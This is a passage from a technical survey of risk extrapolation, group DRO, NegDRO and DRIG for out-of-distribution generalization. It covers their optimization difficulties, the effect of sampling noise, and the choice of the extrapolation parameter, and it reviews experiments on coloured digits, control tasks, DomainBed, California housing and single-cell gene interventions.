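Consider two environments with a single input $X$ and the predictor $bX$. The mean square of $X$ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, the mean square of $Y$ is 4 and 1, and the mean of $XY$ is 1/2 in both. The risks are

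$$R_1(b) = b^2 - b + 4, \qquad R_2(b) = 4b^2 - b + 1.$$

Both are convex, and they cross at $b = -1$ and $b = 1$. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two, which is also convex, and returns $b = 1/2$. Between the crossings the first environment has the higher risk, so the MM-REx objective there is

$$(1+\alpha)R_1 - \alpha R_2 = (1-3\alpha)b^2 - b + 4 + 3\alpha.$$

Once α exceeds 1/3, this curves downward. At α = 1 it has a peak at $b = -1/4$, and the full objective has a local minimum at each crossing, with a value of 4 at $b = 1$ and 6 at $b = -1$. Gradient descent that starts to the left of the peak stops at $b = -1$, the worse minimum. The same problem arises with V-REx, because its penalty here is $\tfrac{9\beta}{4}(1-b^2)^2$, which is zero at both crossings.

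With several inputs, the curvature of a weighted squared-error risk is twice the weighted sum of the matrices $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]$, so a negative weight can make the curvature negative in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that existing convergence results for group DRO apply when the extrapolated risks are convex, but leaves open when they are convex.

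### A game with many rounds

How hard can the search get? Rosenfeld and colleagues approach this through a repeated game. In the single-round version, the adversary always picks a corner of the ambiguity set, whether or not negative weights are allowed, so extrapolation looks no harder than interpolation. In their version, each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses parameters $\theta_t$.
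2. The adversary, who has seen them, chooses weights $\lambda_{t,e}$ on the $m$ environments.
3. The learner incurs the weighted risk $f_t(\theta_t) = \sum_e \lambda_{t,e}R_e(\theta_t)$ and can use $f_t$ in later rounds.

The learner starts without training data, and the $m$ environments serve only to define what the adversary may play. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

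$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta).$$

This regret is a total over rounds, unlike the regret within one environment that some group DRO variants minimize. If the total grows more slowly than $T$ (*sublinear* regret), the average excess loss per round goes to zero.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for mixtures, every learner's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to $\log T$ when the risks are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive level. The constant depends on how large a gradient the adversary can force regardless of what the learner plays, but not directly on the number of environments.

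Pooled training achieves this rate by minimizing, in each round, the total risk over all the environments seen so far. For example, suppose $Y$ is always 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, and the learner predicts a constant. Pooled training then predicts the average of past outcomes. If the adversary alternates between the environments and the first prediction is 0, the regret is 7.1 after 100 rounds and 11.7 after 10,000, so the average regret per round falls from 0.071 to 0.0012.

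Restricting the adversary to mixtures does not improve the rate, because $\log T$ is also the best possible rate against arbitrary strongly convex losses.

### Negative weights in the game

Affine combinations with weights of at least −α make the game much harder.

| Weights | Adversary | Best achievable growth of regret | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | Sees the parameters each round | $\log T$ | Pooled training |
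| At least −α | Sees the parameters each round | $T$ | None has sublinear regret |
| At least −α | Fixes the whole sequence in advance | $\sqrt T$ | Pooled training with added noise |

The proof for the second row uses only two losses, $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \theta^2/(2\alpha)$. At α = 1, if the learner picks $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the adversary chooses twice the first loss minus the second, which is $1.5\theta^2 - \theta^4$. For any other $\theta$, it chooses $\theta^2$. The learner's loss is never negative. If the adversary chooses $1.5\theta^2 - \theta^4$ in most rounds, $\theta = 2$ would have had a loss of −10 in each of those rounds. Otherwise, $\theta = 0$ would have had zero loss in every round, while the learner lost at least 1 in at least half of them.

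A squared error cannot be −10, so the combination in this proof is a signed measure, not a possible environment. The result is correct for the extrapolated set as defined, but it is less informative about a set that excludes the impossible points.

The third row hides a computational problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard even when the adversary commits to the sequence in advance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. They encode a graph problem in the losses. A *stable set* is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and even approximating the size of the largest one is NP-hard. If $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix and $\theta$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, a classical theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives

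$$\frac{1}{\text{size of the largest stable set}} = \min_\theta \; \theta^\top(I+A)\theta.$$

For three vertices in a row, the largest stable set consists of the two ends, and weights of (½, 0, ½) give the minimum of ½. The function $\theta^\top(I+A)\theta$ is generally not convex, but it is an affine combination of two convex ones. With $n$ vertices, these are

$$f_1 = \frac{\theta^\top(nI+A)\theta}{1+\alpha}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{n-1}{\alpha}\,\|\theta\|^2, \qquad (1+\alpha)f_1 - \alpha f_2 = \theta^\top(I+A)\theta.$$

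A learner with sublinear regret against this combination would eventually reveal the size of the largest stable set to within a factor of two. The construction works for any positive α.

The same difficulty can occur in MM-REx. If a large enough constant is added to $f_1$, for example by unpredictable outcome noise, the first environment becomes the worst everywhere. The MM-REx objective over these $\theta$ is then the graph function plus a constant.

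The method in the third row adds a random linear function of the parameters to the total past risk and minimizes the sum. It attains the $\sqrt T$ rate only with a subroutine that approximately minimizes non-convex functions, which is the hard part of the problem. Negative weights therefore require far more computation, while the best regret rises only from $\log T$ to $\sqrt T$.

### One unseen environment

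Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that pooled training, or its noisy version, is minimax-optimal for both kinds of shift, meaning that no other method's worst-case regret grows more slowly. Pooled training may still do poorly in the next environment.

Suppose colour matches the label for 90% of digits in fifty environments, 80% in another fifty, and 10% in the last one. Over all 101 environments, the error rates of the colour rule add up to 15.9, and those of the shape rule to 25.25. The colour rule therefore has no regret relative to the shape rule, although it mislabels 90% of the digits in the only environment that anyone wanted to test. (Error rates are not strongly convex, but the comparison with a fixed predictor works the same way.)

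Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a single further round after $t$ environments adds regret of at least order $1/t$, which pooled training attains. But this regret is again the excess loss over the best fixed predictor, so when the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1, the loss in each round stays close to 1 however small the regret becomes.

The repeated game also lets the learner use feedback from each test environment to retrain, which domain generalization does not. A hospital that deploys a model once cannot rely on the model's average performance over thousands of later hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues present their game as a supplement to the single-round one. They also take the failures of pooled training in practice as evidence that reweighting the training environments may be a poor model of new ones.

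### Why gradient descent works for NegDRO

NegDRO minimizes the same non-convex objective as MM-REx, but Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on it ends up near the causal predictor. They assume that the equations are linear and that the shifts are, in a weighted average, strictly stronger in one group of environments than in another.

A short calculation shows why. In the earlier notation, $u$ is the transformed coefficient error, $h$ is the part of the gradient that all environments share, and $\lambda$ measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. At a stationary point, the derivative in the direction of $u$ is zero under some worst-case choice of weights. Since each risk is quadratic in $u$, this reduces the objective there to $F_\alpha = \sigma_Y^2 + h^\top u$. The lower bound used earlier, which holds for any predictor, is

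$$F_\alpha \ge \sigma_Y^2 + 2h^\top u + (1+\alpha m)\lambda\|u\|^2.$$

Combining the two gives

$$\|u\| \le \frac{\|h\|}{\lambda(1+\alpha m)}.$$

When α is large, every stationary point, including any local minimum or saddle point, is therefore close to the causal predictor, so descent cannot get stuck far from it. The objective can still curve downward. In the example where the shifts have mean squares of (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1), it does so along the first two directions wherever the second environment is the worst, once α is large enough.

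The example with two minima violates the assumptions. Its risks differ by $3b^2 - 3$, which is zero at two values of $b$. With one input and additive shifts, the difference would be a multiple of $u^2$, which is zero only at the causal predictor.

Wang and colleagues' result does not conflict with the NP-hardness result, which shows that no efficient method works for every collection of strongly convex losses. The hard cases encode an arbitrary graph in the curvature of the losses and restrict the parameters to non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues consider a much narrower class of problems and let the coefficients take any value. They also measure the distance to the causal predictor rather than the regret against an adversary.

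Their main algorithm makes the objective smooth by subtracting $\mu\|w\|^2$, a small penalty on the mixture weights $w$. The worst-case weights are then unique and change gradually with the coefficients. Each step finds these weights for the current coefficients and takes a gradient step on the resulting weighted risk. After $T$ steps, the algorithm returns the coefficients at which the gradient was smallest. A larger $\mu$ moves the solution away from the causal predictor, while a smaller one requires shorter steps, so they set $\mu$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. A second algorithm avoids the penalty and has the same convergence rate.

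With $p$ inputs and $n$ samples in each environment, the distance from the causal coefficients is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha m} + \Big(\frac{1}{T}\Big)^{1/4} + \Big(\frac{p}{n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Halving the last two terms takes 16 times as many steps and 16 times as much data, whereas ordinary regression needs only four times the data to halve its error. The slow rate is to be expected from a method that compares risks, because a coefficient error of size $\|u\|$ changes the differences between risks by only about $\|u\|^2$, while sampling errors in the risks are of order $n^{-1/2}$. In simulations with up to 20,000 samples per environment, the error fell roughly as $n^{-1/4}$. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach $n^{-1/2}$.

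The guarantee is much weaker when only the effects of $Y$ vary. The sampling term becomes $n^{-1/8}$, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-20}$ steps, so halving the error would take about a million times as many steps. Wang and colleagues say these rates may not be the best possible.

### Against searching through subsets

The older alternative is to test every subset of the inputs for invariance. A set of $p$ inputs has $2^p$ subsets, about a million for 20 inputs and 34 million for 25.

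Wang and colleagues compared NegDRO with two such methods, invariant causal prediction and EILLS, a least-squares method that penalizes correlation between the selected inputs and the prediction error. They used four environments with 5,000 samples each, between 5 and 120 inputs, and a limit of 30 minutes per run. Invariant causal prediction reached the time limit at 20 inputs and EILLS at 25. NegDRO was the only method whose estimates stayed close to the causal coefficients at every number of inputs, and its run time grew only polynomially.

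However, EILLS was the most accurate method wherever it finished, up to 20 inputs, so subset search may be worth the longer running time for problems of that size. DRIG and Causal Dantzig were also fast, but did well only with five inputs. The simulation left all the additional inputs unshifted, which violates the assumptions of both methods.

### Noise in the estimated risks

Two environments with equal risks will almost never have equal risks in a sample. Let $v_e$ be the variance of the loss across individual examples in environment $e$, and $n_e$ the number of examples. If the samples are independent, the expected variance of the estimated risks of a fixed predictor is

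$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m) + \frac{m-1}{m^2}\sum_e \frac{v_e}{n_e}.$$

V-REx multiplies the whole expression by β, including the second term, which is noise unrelated to differences between environments. The smallest environment usually contributes most to this noise. For example, a hospital with 10,000 patients and one with 50 give nearly the same noise term as two hospitals with 100 patients each.

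Sampling noise can make V-REx favour the colour rule over the intended shape rule. For the coloured digits with colour agreement of 90% and 80%, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20%, with a true variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's error rate is 25% in both environments, so its true variance is zero, but its measured error rates are noisier. With 12 digits per environment, the expected penalty is 0.0078 for the shape rule and 0.0077 for the colour rule. The colour rule also has a lower average error, so its V-REx objective is lower on average at every β.

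With log loss, the noise also discourages confident predictions. A predictor that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has the same loss on every example, so its estimated risks are equal in any sample. The best shape predictor assigns 75% to the label that shape indicates. Its loss is much higher for digits with flipped labels, so its estimated risks differ by chance. At β = 10,000, which came close to removing the colour coefficient with unlimited data, the shape predictor's expected V-REx objective is worse than the constant predictor's unless each environment has more than about 4,300 digits. Training on smaller batches would shrink a model's predictions towards 50%.

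One remedy is to estimate the noise term from the spread of the losses and subtract it. Another is to replace each squared difference in risk with the product of two differences from independent batches, which has the correct expectation. Both corrections can make the estimated penalty negative, and neither makes it less noisy.

MM-REx has a similar problem. Its penalty is proportional to the gap between the risks, and the gap due to noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. If the true error rate is 25% in both environments, the rates estimated from 100 digits in each differ by about 5 percentage points on average.

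Larger weights also magnify sampling error. The earlier estimate of 0.9 for the share of cows missed on the beach came from weighting two error rates by 8 and −7. Its standard error is 0.12 with 1,000 cow pictures from each country and 0.38 with 100 from each. With only 100, the estimate is nearly useless even if the beach lies exactly on the line through the two countries.

### When the network fits everything

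A large network can bring its training loss close to zero in every environment, and the risks are then nearly equal whatever features it uses. If the risks are non-negative and add up to $\delta$, their variance is at most $\delta^2(m-1)/m^2$. The V-REx penalty therefore shrinks faster than the training loss. Yoshida and Slavakis give a similar bound for IRMv1 and point out that the IRMv1 penalty can be small in the training environments but large in the test environment.

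In the earlier V-REx example, risks of 0.10 and 0.20 led to weights of −2 and 3. Once the risks fall to 0.001 and 0.002, the weights at the same β are 0.475 and 0.525, which is almost ordinary pooled training. MM-REx keeps its weights of −α and 1 + α until the gap between the risks closes, but with log loss, those weights multiply gradients that also vanish on examples the network has memorized.

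This is why it matters when the penalty starts. A network can fit the coloured digits by following the colour and memorizing the 10% to 20% that are exceptions, and a penalty that starts afterwards has little difference in risk left to reduce. A very strong penalty from the first step favours the initial predictions, which are close to 50% and already have nearly equal risks, and with small batches the noise term holds them there. The penalty has to take effect after the network has learned something useful but before it has memorized the exceptions. The right time depends on the network, the learning rate and the data, so it has to be tuned too.

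Group DRO has the same weakness. A large network can memorize the few Waterbirds pictures of waterbirds on land. The worst training loss is then near zero, even if the network mislabels most new pictures of this kind. Stopping early or penalizing large parameters keeps the network from memorizing the rare group, so its loss stays high and group DRO continues to give it weight.

Later papers disagree about how much group DRO adds to such regularization. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues as finding that group DRO does not improve on ordinary training with strong regularization, whereas Krueger and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that it brings significant gains on rare groups for a network with 100% training accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues see their noisy version of pooled training as a theoretical argument for regularization. The connection is loose, because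 a random linear term does not prevent memorization the way early stopping does.

### Choosing α without the test environment

Held-out examples from the training environments are a poor guide for choosing α. Extrapolation sacrifices accuracy in those environments for robustness in others, so validating on them tends to favour no extrapolation. The natural alternative is to leave out one whole environment, train on the others at several values of α, and measure the risk in the omitted environment.

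Suppose three hospitals have laboratory machines with noise levels of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the risks when each hospital is left out in turn, and the risk when a model trained on all three is used in a new hospital whose machine has a noise level of 10.

| α | Average risk in the hospital left out | Highest risk in the hospital left out | Risk in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
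| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Causal predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Choosing α by the average risk gives α = 0, which does worse in the new hospital than the causal predictor. Extrapolation helps only in the test that leaves out the noisiest hospital, and the other two tests outweigh it. Choosing α by the highest risk gives α = 1, which happens to work well here. But no test of this kind can show how a model will do at a noise level of 10, because no training hospital has noise close to that level.

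Leaving out an environment can show whether extrapolation helps with changes about as large as those already in the data, and whether a given α reduces accuracy too much. It cannot reveal a change in a new direction. For example, if a second machine works equally well in all three hospitals, it also works well in whichever one is left out, so the table would give no reason to avoid relying on it.

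The selected α also has a different effect once the held-out environment is added back. The enlargement factor $1+m\alpha$ depends on the number of environments $m$, so α = 1 gives a factor of three with two environments and four with three. Keeping the factor at three with three environments would require α = 2/3. Leave-one-out selection fails completely with only two training environments, as in the coloured-digit task, because it leaves a single environment, whose weight must be 1 at every α.

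The choice of α therefore has to rely on outside knowledge, such as the highest noise level that the manufacturer's specification permits. For the original pair of hospitals, with noise levels of 1 and 2, a limit of 10 gives α = 8. No comparable specification exists for images.

Krueger and colleagues call access to the test environment inappropriate in domain generalization, where the aim is to do well on unknown distributions. In their table for the coloured digits, they strike through the results for V-REx, MM-REx and IRM because the settings were tuned on the test set. Such tuning uses information about how far away the test environment is, when α is supposed to be a guess at that distance. It also favours methods with more settings, since each setting is another chance to match the test data. On the coloured digits, selecting by test score can reward a model for learning the reversed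 correlation, because always predicting against the colour gives a test error of 10%, compared with 25% for predicting from shape.

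## What experiments on images, control tasks and gene data found

Measured risks can show that a test environment lies outside one of the sets. No mixture of training environments has a higher risk than the worst single one, so a test risk above the largest training risk means the test environment is outside the mixture set. If a predictor has the same risk in every training environment, any different test risk means the test environment is outside the affine extension. Both checks need risks measured on fresh examples, because a network can memorize the ones it trained on. A test environment that passes a check with one predictor may still lie outside the set, since it might fail with another.

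### Coloured digits

The best-known results for risk extrapolation come from the coloured-digit task, where colour matches the label for 90% of digits in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the accuracies reported in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Every method that succeeded in ignoring colour used settings tuned on the test environment.

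| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Implied gap between training error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 | 0.4 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 | 0.8 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| Pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| Network that sees no colour | 73.5 | 73.0 | 0.1 |

The last column follows from treating the test environment as an affine combination of the two training environments, with weights of −7 and 8. The test error therefore exceeds the average training error by 7.5 times the gap between the two training error rates. For V-REx, a gap of 0.4 percentage points is enough to explain the whole drop from 71.5% to 68.7%. With 25,000 digits in each training environment, sampling alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. These figures are rough because the training accuracies include some memorization.

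Group DRO fails the mixture check badly, with an error of about 11% in training and 78% at test time. Its advantage over pooled training is 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 4.6. Both methods exceed 85% accuracy in training, the highest possible using only colour and shape, so both networks had begun to memorize the training data.

Krueger and colleagues also varied the V-REx penalty. Worst-case training risk was lowest at β = 100, which makes it the best setting by group DRO's criterion. Larger penalties raised the training risks and made performance more even across levels of colour agreement. This is the clearest evidence that handling a reversed correlation may require worse training results.

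The timing of the penalty also mattered. The best runs increased it after about 100 passes through the data. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty when training accuracy starts to diverge from validation accuracy, a rule that needs no test data. On the digits, this happened at about the right time. But they derived the rule from those same runs and had not tried it on another task.

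### Digits with a second shift

Krueger and colleagues then made three harder versions of the task, in which the training environments also differ in their inputs. The first varies the share of small digits. The second drops the digits 0 and 5 and varies the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7. The third uses two versions of each colour and varies how often each version appears. A parameter $p$ between 0 and 0.5 sets the size of the added shift, and at $p = 0$ the two training environments have no inputs in common.

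V-REx did better than IRM in all three versions, averaged over three runs per setting. To check whether poor tuning of IRM explained this, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each value of $p$. For strong shifts, IRM did not beat chance with any combination. At $p = 0.1$, V-REx beat chance with 4.4% of the combinations when the share of small digits varied and with 23.7% when the other digit shares varied. At $p = 0.2$, it beat chance with 2.0% of the combinations when the colour versions varied.

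V-REx can work where IRM can't, but only with settings that are hard to find. It succeeded less often under milder shifts because it more often learned a degenerate rule, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests.

The test environment is probably outside the affine extension here. Suppose that small digits make up a share $p$ of one training environment and $1-p$ of the other. Reaching 10% colour agreement still takes weights of −7 and 8, which give a share of small digits of $-7p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 15p$. This is between 0 and 1 only if $p$ is between 0.47 and 0.53. At $p = 0.1$ it would be 6.5, or 650% of the digits. V-REx's success here must therefore come from the pressure towards equal risks, which happened to favour shape, and not from an ambiguity set that contains the test environment.

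### Robots with a copied sensor

The control tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. At each step the agent observes the robot's state with added noise, along with a clean copy of one or two state variables multiplied by a factor η. η is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. The clean copy is more informative than the noisy state, but its relation to the reward changes with η. A network that predicts the next three rewards helps the agent learn a representation of its observations.

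Krueger and colleagues tuned the penalty on a pole-balancing task and then used the same settings for a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs on each, risk extrapolation did better than both IRM and pooled training. This is a cleaner test than the coloured digits because they tuned the penalty on a separate task.

It's less clear why the method worked. The test environment is not an affine combination of the training environments, even if only second moments matter. The average product of the copy and the state grows as 1, 2 and 3 across the three environments, while the copy's mean square grows as 1, 4 and 9. Weights of −1 and 2 on the training environments give the correct product, 3, but a mean square of 7 instead of the required 9.

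A linear version of the task makes the result more puzzling. In this version, the reward is a state variable $s$ with variance 1, and the agent sees $s$ plus noise of variance 1, along with the copy $\eta s$.

| Predictor | Risk at η = 1 | Risk at η = 2 | Risk at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Group DRO, and MM-REx at any α | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Best predictor without the copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

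The predictor in the middle row gives the noisy observation a weight of 0.1 and the copy a weight of 0.6. The part of its error that depends on the state is $0.3s$ at η = 1 and $-0.3s$ at η = 2. The squares are equal, so V-REx also approaches this predictor as β grows. Two values of η are not enough to rule out reliance on the copy, just as two fixed values of an input were not enough in the first REx recovery theorem. In this model, extrapolation should perform worse than pooled training.

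The real tasks have several state variables, non-linear rewards and a finite penalty, and the agent's behaviour changes the data it collects. Krueger and colleagues attribute the gain to robustness against changes in the inputs, which outweighed the harm from unequal noise. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but the comparison with IRM and pooled training doesn't rule out others.

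### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed test suite in 2020 to compare domain generalization methods under the same rules. They found that no method reliably beat pooled training. Krueger and colleagues then tested V-REx on the four DomainBed data sets that needed the least compute, and chose the settings using held-out examples from the training environments. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over three splits of the data.

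| Method | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

V-REx's lead of more than 50 points on the coloured digits shrinks to 0.1 in DomainBed, partly because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the scores. The reversed environment is therefore used for training in two of the three tests, and in those tests colour no longer predicts the label consistently across the training environments.

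| Colour agreement in training | Colour agreement at test | Weights that give the test environment | Accuracy of the best rule for the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10% | −7 and 8 | 10% |
| 90% and 10% | 80% | 7/8 and 1/8 | 75% |
| 80% and 10% | 90% | 8/7 and −1/7 | 75% |

These accuracies average 53%, close to what all three methods achieved. Pooled training already does about as well as possible on two of the tests, one inside the mixture set and one that needs an α of only 1/7. Only the test with weights of −7 and 8 needs much extrapolation, so even V-REx's original lead on that test would raise the average by only about 17 points.

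Model selection can also explain why that gain disappears. When the reversed environment is used for testing, the colour rule scores 85% on held-out training examples and the shape rule scores 75%, so selection on these examples rejects any penalty strong enough to remove colour. The two sets of results therefore differ mainly in what information the experimenters used to choose settings. Tuning on the test environment finds good settings that DomainBed's procedure misses.

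The VLCS and PACS image data sets show a smaller version of the same effect. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In earlier experiments with a different network, Krueger and colleagues tuned every method on the VLCS test results, and V-REx beat pooled training by 1.7 points, 73.3% to 71.6%. With the same settings on PACS, it led by 0.5 points. In DomainBed, the leads are 0.5 points on VLCS and 0.1 on PACS, though an unknown part of the drop is due to the change of network.

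Yoshida and Slavakis note that IRM's successors also often fail to beat well-tuned pooled training, and better selection would not fix a penalty that large networks satisfy too easily.

### Environments that do not overlap

Extrapolation can help little on PACS. A pencil sketch has practically no chance of appearing in a collection of photographs, paintings or cartoons, so any weighted sum of those three distributions, even with negative weights, gives sketches practically no probability. Held-out sketches therefore fall outside both the convex hull and the extrapolated set, and a method can succeed on them only if its features happen to transfer.

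Negative weights add no valid distributions here either. If some pictures occur only in the photograph collection, a negative weight on that collection gives them a negative probability. The extrapolated set then contains the same valid distributions as the mixture set, plus signed measures. The flat results on PACS are expected given this geometry, so they provide little evidence about how well extrapolation works when a correlation changes in strength across overlapping environments.

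Waterbirds has the same non-overlapping structure, but its test distribution lies inside the mixture set because all four combinations of bird and background appear in training. Models are usually judged by their accuracy on the worst group, which is one corner of the set. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so its training objective matches the test measure. Later papers disagree, as noted above, about how much group DRO improves on strong regularization alone.

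A gain on the rarest group would barely change average accuracy. A model could mislabel all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land and lose only 1.2 points of accuracy on the training set. Results on Waterbirds can show at most that group DRO protects a rare group labelled in advance, and they provide no evidence about how it performs on a new background.

### House prices in unseen counties

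Freni and colleagues tested worst-case training on the 1990 California census, with counties as environments. The data cover 20,640 small areas, and the task is to predict each area's median house value from six variables, such as median income and average number of rooms. They divided the 25 largest counties into five regional groups, trained on four groups at a time and recorded the largest mean squared error among the five counties left out.

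Their forest keeps the branches of an ordinary random forest but changes the values at the leaves to minimize the largest risk in any training county, which is also the objective of group DRO.

| Counties left out | Linear regression | Ordinary forest | Worst-case forest | Magging | Group DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 11.978 | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 |
| Group II | 0.605 | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
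| Group III | 1.226 | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 |
| Group IV | 0.962 | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 |
| Group V | 0.714 | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The worst-case forest had the lowest error in four groups, and three of its improvements over the ordinary forest were statistically significant. The improvement was 23% in group III but only 3% to 7% in the other three groups. In group II, where the counties are relatively easy to predict, its error was 24% higher.

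Freni and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of five test counties, and the worst-case forest won in 126 of them. They report a p-value of 0.0001, but the test treats the draws as independent. The sets overlap heavily because they come from only 25 counties, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

The group DRO network did worse than the ordinary forest in every group of counties. Since the worst-case forest pursues the same objective, this is probably due more to the network and its training than to the mixture set. The simulations also suggest this. In one with three environments and test data from those same environments, the worst-case forest reduced the largest error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the lowest achievable value of 16.6. Its average error rose only from 12.8 to 13.7, although training took about a second instead of a tenth of a second. When all the environments were identical,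 the worst-case forest matched the ordinary one, while the group DRO network again did worst.

A new county may not be a mixture of the others. Models trained on a single county did consistently badly in Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo, while errors within each county were fairly stable. This suggests that prices follow a different pattern in those three counties, though each could still be a mixture of several other counties. The forest's gains on unseen counties are encouraging, but group DRO's guarantee may not explain them.

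### Disabled genes

Gene experiments come closest to the causal theory because their environments differ through interventions. Yang and colleagues used measurements from individual human cells to predict the activity of the gene EIF1 from that of nine other genes. The training data contained 11,485 untouched cells and 1,865 cells from ten interventions, one on each of the ten genes. Each intervention suppressed its gene with a technique called CRISPR interference.

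Each of the 50 test environments suppresses a gene outside this group. Yang and colleagues chose the ones where least squares fitted to the untouched cells did worst. This makes the test demanding but also biases it against least squares, so comparisons among the robust methods are more informative than comparisons with least squares.

The experiment compared linear predictors trained with different numbers of interventions, using about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the largest mean squared error over the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws. The reweighting method penalizes an expected error that varies with the prediction.

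| Interventions in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Reweighting | DRIG with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 1.034 | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.729 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
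| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG's advantage over least squares grew from 11% with one intervention to 25% with five. This fits its theory, since each new intervention can add a direction to the set of shifts DRIG protects against. DRIG also did better than anchor regression throughout, as expected if the interventions change variances as well as means. The reweighting method stayed near 0.73 regardless of the number of interventions. It did better than DRIG with up to three interventions and worse with five or more.

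Every number in the table comes from the setting that did best on the test environments. If the grid of settings included γ = 1, where DRIG and anchor regression both reduce to pooled least squares, neither method could do worse than least squares when tuned this way. With no interventions in training, the reweighting method did best with the largest penalty tried in every draw, so a larger one might have done better. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing the penalty from the training data alone.

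This helps to reconcile the table with the gene experiment by Kostin and colleagues, where DRIG and anchor regression did worse than least squares when the test cells had a different gene disabled from the training cells. Their training sets contained one intervention each. In the table, DRIG also gains least with one intervention, despite the favourable tuning and the selection of test environments that were hard for least squares.

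The test environments are almost certainly outside the affine extension. The squared-error risk of a linear predictor depends on 55 second moments, one for each pair of the ten genes and one for each gene with itself. The untouched cells and ten interventions span at most ten dimensions of this 55-dimensional space, and suppressing an unrelated gene would produce moments within those ten dimensions only by chance.

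DRIG's guarantee covers all noise up to a bound, including noise that no weighted sum of the training environments reproduces. If the ten interventions together add noise in every direction, the bound allows some extra noise in every direction. That makes DRIG a better match for this problem than the extrapolated set taken literally, as long as linear equations describe the cells fairly well. One of the ten interventions acts on EIF1, the outcome, so the outcome's equation is not the same in every training environment, and equal risk would not identify the causal predictor.

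Yang and colleagues did not include group DRO, V-REx or MM-REx in their comparison. In an earlier comparison on the same ten genes and 50 difficult test environments, group DRO did worse than DRIG and anchor regression at the penalty strengths that made those two robust. DRIG's largest error fell as γ increased to about 5, then changed little.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extends DRIG to non-linear relations. A neural network compresses the inputs into a few hidden variables whose distribution in each environment is close to Gaussian, and DRIG then fits a linear predictor to those variables. DRIG's finite-strength guarantee still holds if the true causal equations are linear in the hidden variables and the network recovers these variables up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift.

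On the same gene data, this method generally had lower errors than neural networks trained with IRM or on pooled data. Its advantage grew with γ and levelled off above γ = 10. The number of hidden variables to use was not clear from the data, so Sola and colleagues had to choose it by judgement. In their simulations, IRM did worse than pooled training, possibly because it guards against unlimited shifts and the test shifts were finite. The causal predictor has the same drawback when interventions are weak.

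A smaller test used intensive-care records, where the shift between training and test data occurred naturally. The training data came from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, and the test data came from 67 patients at one Boston hospital. The task was to predict heart rate two to three days after admission from 31 measurements. DRIG beat pooled least squares, but group DRO and anchor regression did not. With only 67 test patients from one hospital, it is hard to tell whether DRIG's ambiguity set covered the shift or DRIG did better by chance.
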